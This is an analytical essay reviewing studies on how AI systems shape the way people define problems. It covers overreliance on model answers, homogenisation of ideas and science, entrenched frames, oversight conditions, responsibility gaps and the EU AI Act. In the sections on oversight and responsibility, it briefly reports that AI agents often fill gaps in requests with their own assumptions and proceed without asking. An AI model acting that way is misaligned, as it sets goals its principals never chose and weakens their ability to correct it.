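Shaw and Nave's third experiment shows that people can be more careful with a model's answers when they receive money and feedback. Of 450 participants, 238 earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and found out immediately whether they were right. When they consulted the model and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the control group. They still followed it more than half the time. Because they received both money and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

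Checking may also be hardest when people most want help. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German institute of technology, conducted over about six months. The results are only suggestive because the samples were tiny (21, 36 and 23 people) and the researchers recruited whoever was available, had no control group and ran no significance tests.

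In the third wave, about 74% of participants said they used AI for difficult problems. Accuracy fell from 95% on a simple percentage problem to 48% on the most complex one, though that 48% is only 11 of 23 people. On the most complex problems, participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. They were also more confident that an answer was correct than that they could prove it.

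All of these were mathematical problems, and a frame usually takes more work to check than a calculation. To find out whether tenants are bored, the landlord would have to stand in the lobby and talk to them, or put up a mirror and see what happens. Reading a plausible explanation and accepting it takes much less effort.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a language model that gave them plausible misinformation. Those who relied most on the model often skipped the step of understanding the task first, and copied whole paragraphs. That step is when a person would form their own view of the problem, so skipping it is especially risky for framing.

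### Having no answer of one's own

People accept an answer more easily when they have nothing to compare it with. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 participants across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model they used was nearly always wrong.

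In one experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without AI, but only 3% of the time when they could ask it for advice. In another, among participants who were not paid for accuracy, those with AI were right less often than those without it (10% versus 28%) but were more confident (an average of 76 versus 30). Even when people did not ask for help and a wrong answer simply appeared on the screen, the share who declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

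When people start framing a problem, "we don't know what the problem is yet" is often the right answer. If they become as unwilling to say this as the participants were to say "I don't know", they will stop looking for the problem too early. The experiments show that a ready-made answer can end people's uncertainty without giving them any knowledge, but they did not test whether this happens when people are framing a problem.

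Accepting an AI system's answer can also work well when people have none of their own. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who teamed up with AI agents for 24 matches. On the bonus questions, the human players first agreed on their own answer. They then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and decided on the team's final answer.

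In about half the cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in their answer. They then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Overall, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. They rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one from an AI agent. Gor and colleagues put overreliance at 1.7% and under-reliance at 3.9%.

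These players did much better than the participants in the experiments with misleading AI answers. They knew the game well, and the AI agents were often right. They also had to commit to an answer before seeing the agents' answers, which may have protected them. They improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed, the players' success in picking the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament.

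Even so, an agent's agreement could mislead the players. When one agent supported their wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the players failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. They also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that an answer was correct.

A landlord who describes the problem as speed and gets back three definitions all about speed may take this as confirmation, when the model has only followed the description. Knowing more about framing may offer some protection. Shin and colleagues suspected that novices accept a model's frames more readily than experts do, but they couldn't determine this from their data.

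### Fixation on an early example

Designers who see an example tend to reproduce its features, even when told not to. Researchers call this design fixation. It limits the ideas people come up with, whereas anchoring shifts how they judge something.

In a 2024 experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues, as summarised in *FocusGen* (2026), people who used an AI image generator became more fixated and produced fewer and less varied ideas than people who used traditional sources of inspiration. According to *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), the results also suggest people can shift their fixation from the original example to the AI-generated images. Cheng and Houben argue that AI insights can come too early. They rely partly on such design research because they found little work on overreliance in sensemaking.

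One explanation, from *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces*, is that seeing a generated design turns an open-ended problem into the narrower task of responding to that design. Participants often changed or added elements but kept the design's underlying structure.

If an AI system responds to the elevator complaints with a drawing of a lobby screen that shows live waiting times, the tenants may ask for larger numbers or a better position on the wall. They will have taken part in the design and may be pleased with the result, but nobody is likely to suggest a mirror any more.

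### From answers to frames

We can't estimate how often people adopt bad frames from the experiments with logic puzzles, film details and quiz questions, because all the tasks had right answers and most participants had little at stake. A landlord knows the building and has to pay for any new motor, so has good reason to be more careful. Cheng and Houben infer from earlier studies that people are warier of algorithms when a bad decision would have serious consequences.

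Other differences make overreliance on frames more likely, and the lack of feedback may be the most important. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an advisor, usually a language model. Some models always argued for the right answer, and others always argued for a wrong one.

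When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the consistently helpful models persuaded them 67% of the time and the consistently wrong ones 21%. Without this feedback, the helpful models persuaded them 38% of the time and the wrong ones 48%, so the participants had apparently not worked out which models to trust.

People who adopt a frame seldom get such feedback. If the landlord buys a new motor and the complaints fall a little, the frame will seem right, and the landlord won't learn that mirrors would have reduced complaints more for a fraction of the price. A landlord could use the same AI system for years without finding out how good it is at defining problems.

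People can also adopt an AI system's frame without ever choosing to accept or reject it. The quiz players saw their own answer next to the AI answers and had to choose. Someone who asks an agent for a report and gets one back with the gaps in the request already filled has no frame of their own to compare with it. The low overreliance among the quiz players is therefore least informative about cases like this, where AI framing is hardest to notice.

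### When quick adoption is sensible

Adopting a good frame quickly can be reasonable. Shaw and Nave write that cognitive surrender is "not inherently irrational", since a person may do well to defer to a system that performs better. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that following AI advice is usually rational, so they had to look for questions the model would get wrong.

Looking for more frames also takes time, and the search has no natural end. If an AI system suggests that the tenants are bored, the landlord can put up a mirror that afternoon. Another week of interviews to check whether a better frame exists could easily cost more than the mirror. Someone who adopts the suggestion at once, with little thought, may still have made a good decision.

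This argument is strongest when a frame is easy to try and to abandon, and when the person who adopts it will notice if it fails. It is much weaker for the hospitals that used predicted costs to measure need. The cost data made some patients look less ill than they were, so when the programme missed them, the hospitals had no obvious way to notice the error.

Whether deferring makes sense also depends on how good AI systems are at defining problems. Deferring when unsure worked for the quiz players because the AI answers were right about three times in four. No one has a comparable figure for problem definitions, so a person who adopts an AI system's definition doesn't know how likely it is to be right.

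## What are the risks for organisations and society?

A landlord who adopts a poor definition of the elevator problem wastes money on a motor. Other risks appear only when many people use the same few AI systems, or when an organisation relies on one for years. People may come to frame problems in more similar ways, and provisional frames may become hard to change. People may also lose the skill of framing problems, and those who live with a problem may lose their say in how it is defined.

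When different people use the same AI systems, what they produce becomes more similar. Researchers have measured this homogenisation mostly in stories, ideas and scientific papers, not in how people frame problems. The evidence for the other three risks comes largely from argument and from research on related subjects.

### Many users, few models

If a hundred landlords think about their slow elevators separately, some will decide the problem is speed, and others boredom or peak demand. If they all ask the same chatbot, many will get much the same answer. Using different chatbots may not help much. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 models from four providers produced similar hypotheses for questions in two natural sciences. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026) attributes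 part of the similarity to post-training, in which developers tune a model to give better answers and typically make its output less varied.

The best-known early experiment is by Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, while others could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea or for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, but they also resembled one another more. The increase in similarity was 8.9% of the range of similarity scores among stories written without AI, and 10.7% for writers with access to one idea.

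Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using the model while the stories as a group become less varied. Later research mostly supports this finding. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) analysed creativity and diversity separately across 28 studies of creative tasks. They found that ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less varied when people worked with AI, a large effect.

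How much diversity a population loses also depends on how many people use the AI system. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, express this in a formula. In its simplest version, diversity is the chance that two people picked at random have different answers. If a share *x* of people use the AI system, diversity is:

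D(*x*) = (1 − *x*)² D₀ + *x*² D₁ + 2*x*(1 − *x*) D₀₁

Here D₀ is the diversity among people working alone, D₁ is the diversity among people using AI, and D₀₁ is the chance that two people, one from each group, have different answers.

Suppose landlords who work alone are split equally among five frames, so D₀ is 0.8. Everyone who uses the chatbot gets the same sixth frame, so D₁ is 0 and D₀₁ is 1. When one landlord in six uses the chatbot, diversity rises slightly, to 0.83, because there are now six equally common frames. It falls to 0.70 when half of them use it, and to zero when all of them do. Because the first users add a new frame, a small trial could make the effect of giving everyone the system look better than it would be.

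Nguyen and colleagues then collected short stories and scientific hypotheses, including explanations for why the stars might be vanishing one by one. Quality generally rose with AI use and diversity generally fell, most steeply when people copied the model's answer. But when the model supplied only ideas and people wrote the answers, the hypotheses were more diverse than those from people working alone, and the stories were only slightly less diverse. Participants did not choose whether to use AI. The researchers simulated adoption by mixing answers from the different groups.

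*Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) found that people who received ideas from AI wrote metaphors that were more alike than those of people working alone. When people thought of their own metaphor and used AI only to help explain it, the similarity of their metaphors did not differ significantly from that of people working alone.

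The difference in tasks may explain the disagreement. A metaphor is so short that the idea makes up most of it, whereas someone who turns an idea into a story adds much of their own. A frame is more like a metaphor. "The wait is boring" is already the whole idea, and further writing will not turn it into "too many people arrive at nine".

Designers may be able to restore some of the variety that homogenisation removes. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the single model with a mixture of five models and many personas, diversity was higher in most settings. People also sometimes converge on an answer because it is good. If forty landlords drop their plans for new motors because their tenants really are bored, their answers are less diverse, but they have saved a lot of money. The experiments measure only how similar the answers are, so we can't tell from them whether people have converged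 on a good frame or a bad one.

### The range of topics in science

Scientists frame problems when they choose which questions to pursue. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six natural sciences. They used a language model to identify the 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations.

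To measure the range of topics, the researchers mapped each paper's title and abstract to a point, with papers on similar subjects close together. They then drew samples of papers and measured the distance from the centre of each sample to its farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

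Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same earlier work cited one another 22% less often when that work used AI. The researchers describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many scientists work on a popular topic without engaging much with one another.

Scientists used AI most in areas with plenty of data, while a topic's funding priority and earlier impact hardly affected how much they used it. Bisht and colleagues see this as an example of the McNamara fallacy, in which institutions measure what is easy to measure and end up treating everything else as unimportant. The hospital algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness is a similar case.

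The *Nature* study shows only an association, and most of the papers it covers come from the decades before language models, when using AI meant methods such as image classifiers. It also compares papers that used AI with papers that did not. This comparison doesn't establish the abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied", because the literature as a whole could be as wide as ever even if 0.75% of its papers were similar to each other.

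In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied language models and the choice of research problems, using proposals and awards at two US agencies, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had written or edited, then ranked the abstracts by how much they differed from what the agency had funded the year before. High use of language models, compared with low use, was associated with a drop in this ranking of about five percentile points for NSF awards and four for NIH awards.

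This comparison is fairly careful because it compares proposals by the same investigator. Wording alone doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers had a language model rewrite abstracts from 2021, their average distance from earlier work hardly changed. Still, investigators may use language models more often for routine proposals than for unusual ones, which would produce the same pattern even if the models had no effect on their ideas. At NIH, proposals with more language model use were also about four percentage points more likely to win funding. Qian and colleagues found no such link at NSF.

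*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best counter-evidence. It compares the full texts of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics stayed almost constant in physics and mathematics. It narrowed in computer science, but the narrowing began well before 2022 and has slowed slightly since 2021. In health and life sciences, papers appeared to grow more similar much faster after 2022, largely because many now contained the same standard passages on licensing and contributors' roles. Filtering out 105 terms from these passages removed most of the apparent change.

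*Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that scientists worked across a broader range of fields after 2022, though it doesn't show that language models caused the change.

These results are compatible with the *Nature* study, because papers that use AI can cover a narrower range while the range of science as a whole stays about the same. But they are evidence against any claim that language models have already narrowed science dramatically. They are weaker evidence about frames, since Bekkerman and colleagues compared words and technical terms. Two papers on elevator complaints could share most of their vocabulary even if one treated the problem as scheduling and the other as boredom.

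AI agents can also use more varied methods than concerns about homogenisation suggest. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, which 73 human teams had already studied with the same data. Over 20 runs each, Codex matched the human teams' diversity of methods, and Claude Code tried nearly three times as many statistical models as Codex.

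Everyone in that study received the same question, so it mostly tested how the agents worked within a given frame. But the analysts had some room for framing when they decided which survey answers to combine into an overall measure of support for social policy. On this measure, both agents' estimates differed significantly from the human teams'. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the agents combined a more uniform set of answers, while the human teams chose theirs according to different theories. This is one measure in one study, but it is where we would expect homogenisation of frames to appear.

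### When a provisional frame becomes permanent

Fischer is more concerned with what happens to a frame over time. He argues that people used to rethink a system when it broke down, but that AI hides the breakdowns, turns provisional frames into infrastructure and replaces gradual evolution with continuous optimisation. Organisations would then have systems that correctly solve the wrong problem, and would find this harder and harder to notice.

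Suppose the landlord's software adjusts itself every night to shorten the wait for the lift. Before, a Monday with very long waits would have led to a meeting, where someone might have asked what the tenants were really upset about. Now the software moves the idle lifts to different floors, and the waits are slightly shorter on Tuesday. Over time, the maintenance contract, the manager's bonus and the monthly report all come to depend on the average wait, so anyone who later wants to treat the problem as boredom will have to change those too.

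Fischer doesn't measure any of this. The hospital algorithm is probably the best real example, because it predicted costs well and nothing seemed wrong until outside researchers examined it. By then, the whole industry was predicting cost. But the algorithm was an ordinary predictive model, so the case can't show that newer AI systems entrench frames faster. The grant proposals also fit Fischer's argument, since a model that has learned from past projects might well make new ones more like them, but they fit other explanations equally well.

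Organisations can also entrench frames without AI. Rescue groups in Los Angeles, for example, spent years treating the dog problem as a shortage of adopters. A frame in software may even be easier to change than a habit. Once researchers had found the fault in the hospital algorithm, its maker could test a different target, which nobody can do with the assumptions in a doctor's head. Coding agents should make such changes even easier. But this helps only after someone notices that the frame is wrong, and Fischer worries mainly that nobody will.

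### Losing the skill, or never learning it

People who always start from an AI system's definition of a problem get less practice at defining problems themselves. Over time they may become worse at it, and beginners may never learn how.

There is little direct evidence that letting AI frame problems makes people worse at framing them. The nearest long-term studies concern other abilities. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites one that linked AI use to reduced cognitive activity, and Nguyen and colleagues cite another in which people's work remained homogeneous after they stopped using AI. To test this directly, researchers could follow people at work for a year or more and regularly ask them to frame an unfamiliar problem without help.

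The *Nature* study offers indirect and mixed evidence about beginners. Research teams that used AI had an average of 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. If people learn to choose good questions by working with those who already can, fewer of them are getting the chance. But junior scientists who used AI became project leaders after an expected 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for those who did not. Project leaders have to choose questions, so these scientists may have had more practice at framing. However, they may have become leaders sooner because the most ambitious junior scientists were the quickest to take up AI.

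It is just as unclear whether AI spreads the skill more evenly. Fischer fears that it will widen the gap between experienced and inexperienced designers, but relies on the experiment by Shin and colleagues, which did not establish that the gap had grown. Doshi and Hauser found that AI narrowed the gap between less and more creative writers. Among those who scored lowest on a creativity test, access to five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7% and the usefulness by 11.5%. This put their stories level with those of the most creative writers, who gained almost nothing from the ideas.

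However, writing a better story with AI doesn't make someone a better writer, and the improvement might disappear when they no longer have the model. Workplace research also gives less reason to expect AI to narrow the gaps between people. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation*, a literature review, cites research in which the creative benefits of AI depended on the employee's skill. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* compares scientists who used AI heavily in their writing with those who used it little, and reports that the gap in how widely the two groups explore grew after 2022. It suggests that AI may have reinforced a tendency these scientists already had.

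### Speaking for the people affected

An organisation that wants to know how the people affected by a problem see it can ask them or have an AI model simulate their responses. The model is cheaper and always available. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that simulating a community without its participation treats its members as subjects to observe and model, when their own knowledge and priorities should shape the process. It adds that community members may notice failures in the model that technical reviewers miss.

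Dong and Yakura compared simulated people with the real people they were modelled on. For each participant in the metaphor experiment, they built a persona from details such as age, education and first language, and had three language models write metaphors as that persona. Every simulated group was less diverse than every human group. The best model reached 75.3% of the diversity of people working without AI.

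The researchers tried hard to close the gap. Having the personas write in their native languages and then translate helped somewhat. Making the output more random also helped somewhat, but by then 14.3% of the output from the model that gained most was gibberish.

The experiment shows that a varied list of personas can produce a much less varied set of answers. A landlord who consulted thirty simulated tenants of different ages and backgrounds might wrongly think they had heard the full range of views in the building. However, the experiment tested metaphors, not opinions about housing policy, so it doesn't show whether simulated tenants would complain about the same things as real ones.

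People who have been consulted can also lose their influence if a model misreads their answers. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) compared how models and human experts classified the needs that people described in interviews. The models did worst on physical safety, discrimination and income, which people often mention only indirectly. They also wrongly classified some transcripts that mentioned children under education. An aid agency could therefore use a tool with high overall accuracy and still spend too little on protecting people.

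*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) found similar problems when Llama models analysed interviews with survivors of firearm violence. The results were inconsistent, and the paper concludes that the models were biased against the survivors' experiences.

A model's way of framing a problem may also displace one that a community has developed for itself. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) reports the views of peer specialists, who draw on their own experience to support others with mental health problems, and of the people who use their services. Both groups worried that a model would apply a medical frame and treat a person's way of surviving as a symptom. One service user called this "putting you in a category". The paper did not measure whether this happens, but the concerns come from people who would be the first to notice.

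Comparing AI with human experts can make it look worse than the realistic alternative. Without a tool to sort the replies to the water review, officials might have read only a sample. AI can also help people take part. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native English speakers who had access to AI chose to work with it in another language and have their metaphors translated. Among the people who used AI, this group produced the most diverse metaphors, although the evidence is only suggestive. A city could also use AI translation to hear from tenants who would never write to it in English. The risk of exclusion is greatest when the model replaces these people altogether.

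### Making the model answerable to its users

Fischer's remedy concerns the AI model itself, which he calls the "substrate". Earlier systems in his field let communities inspect and modify the software they depended on. With language models, a few companies control the layer everything else is built on. His principle of "substrate accountability" has four requirements. He states it in one sentence and doesn't explain how to meet it, so the examples here apply it to a tool that sorts replies to a public consultation.

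| Requirement | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Officials and the public can find out which model the tool uses and how its developer trained it. |
| Version awareness | If the developer updates the model halfway through, officials know that the themes may have shifted. |
| A choice of models | Officials can have a second model draw up its own themes and compare the lists. |
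| Community oversight | People affected by the decision can challenge the themes and influence how the tool works. |

Fischer himself doubts that the principle will be fully adopted. He suggests that the cost, complexity and safety requirements of large models will probably keep control with their developers. Safety is the strongest of these reasons, because a community that can change anything about a model can also remove its safeguards. Developers offer partial control, for example by letting customers connect a model to their own documents or fine-tune it, but they decide what customers may change.

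Oversight also takes time that people may not want to give. Fischer asks whether acceptable defaults would serve some users better, and suspects that the communities most harmed by bad frames may be the least able to take part in framing. For example, a tenant with two jobs is unlikely to have time to join a committee on language models.

Having a choice of models may also help less than expected. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that models from different providers tended towards similar ideas, so three models might well offer the landlord three versions of the speed problem. Nguyen and colleagues did increase diversity by combining different models with different personas, but we can't tell from the overall result how much the choice of models contributed.

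Fischer's description of models that users can't modify fits closed models better than open-weight ones. A housing association could download an open-weight model, keep the same version for years and tell its tenants which one it was using. It might still know little about the training data, but it could give tenants the right to add a theme to the list without needing any AI company's permission.

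## How should judgement and responsibility be divided?

A housing association that lets tenants add a theme to the list gives them some say in defining the problem. It still has to decide who makes the final choice, how much to leave to the AI system, and who is responsible if the definition turns out to be a bad one. Most research and law on these questions concerns decisions and actions, so it needs some adapting before it can be applied to problem framing.

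### Who should decide on the definition

Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need?*, propose four attributes for a company to consider before it gives an AI system authority over a decision:

- How routine the problem is. People make fewer errors when they follow a known procedure than when they reason about an unfamiliar situation, and a problem that rarely comes up seldom has a good procedure.
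- How severe the consequences are. One mistake in a chemical plant can spread and become a catastrophe, while other systems are more forgiving.
- How clear the goals are. Finding the cheapest supplier is a measurable goal. Improving workers' health is not, until someone works out what it means.
- How bounded the solutions are. A paint inspector can only accept or reject a part, but a company could build a factory in a great many places.

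Marx and colleagues think AI systems can search a wider range of solutions than people can, so a wide range doesn't by itself count against using AI. But they think AI systems have trouble acting when nobody has set a measurable goal. They apply the attributes to two decisions they had observed in manufacturing companies.

| | Inspecting the paint on car parts | Choosing a site for a new factory |
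|---|---|---|
| Routine? | Yes | No |
| Consequences | Forgiving | Unforgiving |
| Goal | Clear and measurable | Clear and measurable |
| Solutions | Accept or reject | Very many |
| Who should decide | The AI system, with a person checking its decisions on new kinds of part | People, with the AI system screening sites and challenging their reasoning |

In the paint case, the system can reasonably do some of the framing too. The model learns what counts as a defect from the company's thousands of labelled examples, so nobody has to write a definition. If the learned definition is slightly wrong, the company will reject some good parts or pass some scratched ones, and it can correct the labels when someone notices.

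Letting the system frame the factory decision would be much riskier. The goal seems less clear and measurable than Marx and colleagues say, because asking where to build takes for granted that the company should build something. It might do better to expand an old plant or pay another firm to make the product. A system asked to rank sites will probably do so without raising these alternatives, and the company can't easily undo a factory. People should settle what the decision is about before the system starts comparing locations.

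The attributes have a weakness as a guide to who should frame a problem, because they describe a problem that someone has already framed. In the elevator building, the same situation could be described as "bring the average wait below thirty seconds" or "the tenants are threatening to leave". The first is routine, measurable and fairly harmless, so the attributes favour leaving it to the software, while the second is none of those things. Similarly, the hospital algorithm had a clear and measurable goal only because its makers had already chosen to predict cost rather than illness.

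The landlord can avoid this by applying the attributes to the original complaint, before anyone turns it into a target. Unclear goals would then be a reason for people to keep the final say over the definition, though they could still ask an AI system for suggestions.

Marx and colleagues also suggest that a system could check whether it has enough information about a problem and hand authority back if it doesn't. That would be useful, but the agents in the clarification experiments often went ahead when the purpose of a request was vague, so for now a person should make this check. They also propose "intentional inefficiency", in which people occasionally do tasks the system could do, to keep their skills. The framework comes from a short position paper, and nobody has tested whether companies that follow it make better decisions.

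### What a person needs in order to answer for a frame

Giving someone the final say achieves little if that person can't judge or change how the problem is defined. Passi and Singh set out four conditions for effective oversight of an AI agent: knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They meant these for overseeing what the agent does and how it does it, and each condition requires something different when a person oversees how the AI frames the problem.

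| Condition | To oversee an action | To oversee a frame |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail | Know the situation and the people in it, and which frames the system tends to miss |
| Observation | See the steps, data and tools the agent used | See what the system assumed and what the frame leaves out |
| Control | Limit the agent's tools, data and permissions | Have the authority to change the question, even if a superior set it |
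| Intervention | Pause, correct or undo the work in time | Reopen the problem before budgets and contracts depend on the frame |

In the laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging through the air. Ryo, the lead researcher, checked the analysis by plotting the positions of a left and a right leg. A walking fly's legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. Because Ryo knew how flies walk, he could spot some serious errors by glancing at the plot, without reading the agent's records.

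He also knew that the labels are meaningful only while the fly is walking. A fly also moves its legs when it cleans itself, and software could label each of those movements "swing" or "ground" without any sign of an error. This is close to a framing mistake, because the software would be classifying steps when the fly isn't taking any.

A frame is harder to check this quickly, because nobody knows in advance what pattern a good frame should produce. The landlord could compare when tenants complain with how long they wait. If they complain just as much on days when the elevator is fast, speed is probably the wrong frame. But the landlord would have to suspect this before thinking of the comparison.

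Observation is also harder because what a frame omits may matter most. A complete record of an agent's work shows the motors it compared, but may not mention the mirrors it never considered. Asking the agent afterwards why it treated the problem as one of speed may not help much. Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Control over how a problem is framed depends more on the organisation than on the software. A building manager may be allowed to overrule every movement of the elevator but not to question the target average wait, because it is set in the maintenance contract. Passi and Singh recommend that organisations assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. When people oversee how a problem is framed, that authority has to include permission to say that the goal is wrong.

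People usually intervene after someone notices a failure. Passi and Singh note that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because people become complacent. A bad frame can make this worse, since nobody sees a reason to stop software that pursues the wrong goal efficiently. The landlord could agree in advance that everyone will reconsider the definition if, for example, complaints haven't halved by spring.

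All this takes time, and an agent loses much of its value if someone has to examine every assumption it makes. The four attributes can help direct most of the effort to unfamiliar problems with unclear goals and serious consequences. For a routine paint inspection, for example, a manager doesn't need to revisit the purpose every week.

### Blame without control

When these conditions are missing, people may still get the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares these people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human operator absorbs the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technological system, even though the operator had only limited control over it.

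Elish developed the idea from well-known accidents and the press coverage of them, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel showed whether the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it showed that the valve was shut. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency supply.

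The operators made a mistake, and much of the blame fell on them. But the control room had also given them a false picture of the problem. They thought they had too much water when they had too little, and a better-designed panel would have made it much easier to define the problem correctly.

Something similar could happen to an official who approves an AI system's list of themes. Suppose the official has one afternoon to check a list drawn from 50,000 replies before approving it. A year later, a residents' group shows that hundreds of people complained about the regulator and that the list had no theme covering those complaints. The department can truthfully say that a human reviewed the themes, but the official had no time to read the replies and no way to see which themes the tool had left out.

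Not every overseer who gets the blame is a moral crumple zone. If the official had two weeks, a sample of the replies and permission to change the list, but approved it unread, the blame would be fair. Elish's cases show that blame can fall on people with little control, but they are a handful of famous accidents and can't show how often this happens. To apply the idea to a new case, we have to find out what the person could have known and changed.

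### Is anyone responsible?

Elish describes blame that falls on the wrong person. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that with some machines there may be no right person to blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that learns while it operates can change its own rules, so its maker can't predict everything it will do and its operator can't fully control it.
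3. For some of what the machine does, it is therefore unfair to hold either of them responsible.
4. The machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, so nobody is responsible.

Suppose the landlord's software learns from the building's traffic and starts keeping both elevators at the lobby every night. A sick tenant on the ninth floor waits twenty minutes for one and reaches the hospital late. The programmers didn't write that rule, and the landlord didn't know about it. Matthias thought that society would have to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

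Several philosophers deny that the responsibility gap exists or that it is inevitable. Deborah Johnson (2015), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that it depends on how people choose to design AI systems and what they demand of those who build and use them. A society could refuse to allow machines that nobody will answer for. Daniel Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that holding someone responsible covers several practices, which are flexible enough to deal with AI systems.

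Sven Nyholm (2018) argues that automated systems such as self-driving cars usually act together with people, who supervise them and set their goals, and that those people are therefore mainly responsible. His argument fits the elevator case well if the landlord told the software to minimise the average wait. It fits less well if the landlord asked only for a better elevator and the software's AI agent chose to minimise the average wait, because the argument relies partly on people having set the goal.

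Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* that when a machine causes harm even though everyone took proper care, nobody deserves blame and there is no gap in responsibility. Otherwise, the blame belongs indirectly to those who built, sold or regulated a machine that wasn't safe enough. They think the real problem is that a machine may lack the kind of control that would keep its risks acceptable.

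This last reply is the most convincing for framing. An organisation may not be able to predict which assumptions an agent will make, but it can predict that the agent will make some. Several experiments have found that agents fill gaps without asking. An organisation that delegates discretion to agents and never checks their assumptions can't claim that the result was unforeseeable. The gap in responsibility was even smaller in the hospital case, because people chose to predict cost.

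The reply will be little comfort to anyone who was harmed. If the landlord and the programmers all took reasonable care, the sick tenant may find that nobody is to blame. The tenant may still be owed compensation, but the law can provide for that without finding anyone at fault, as it does with some defective products.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring staff and assessing credit. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system, has to make effective oversight possible. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

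- understand its capacities and limitations and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

This list largely overlaps with Passi and Singh's four conditions, but it addresses problem formulation only indirectly. Article 14 requires oversight while the system is in use, to limit risks that arise when people use the system for its "intended purpose" or misuse it in foreseeable ways. The provider sets that purpose. Deciding whether a system is high-risk also starts from the purpose "as specified by the provider", according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*.

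Suppose a European hospital chose patients for extra care using an algorithm that predicted their costs, and the law classed the algorithm as high-risk. A doctor could ignore the score for any patient, and the hospital could stop using the software. To understand its limitations, they would need to know that it predicted cost, not illness. But Article 14 would not give the doctor a right to have the algorithm predict something else, and someone watching for anomalies might find none, because it predicted costs accurately.

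Article 10, on data, comes closer to the problem because it covers the assumptions that providers make about what their data are supposed to measure and represent. A provider that used cost to represent illness would have to address that assumption while developing the system. The duty still belongs to the provider, so doctors and patients gain no say in the choice.

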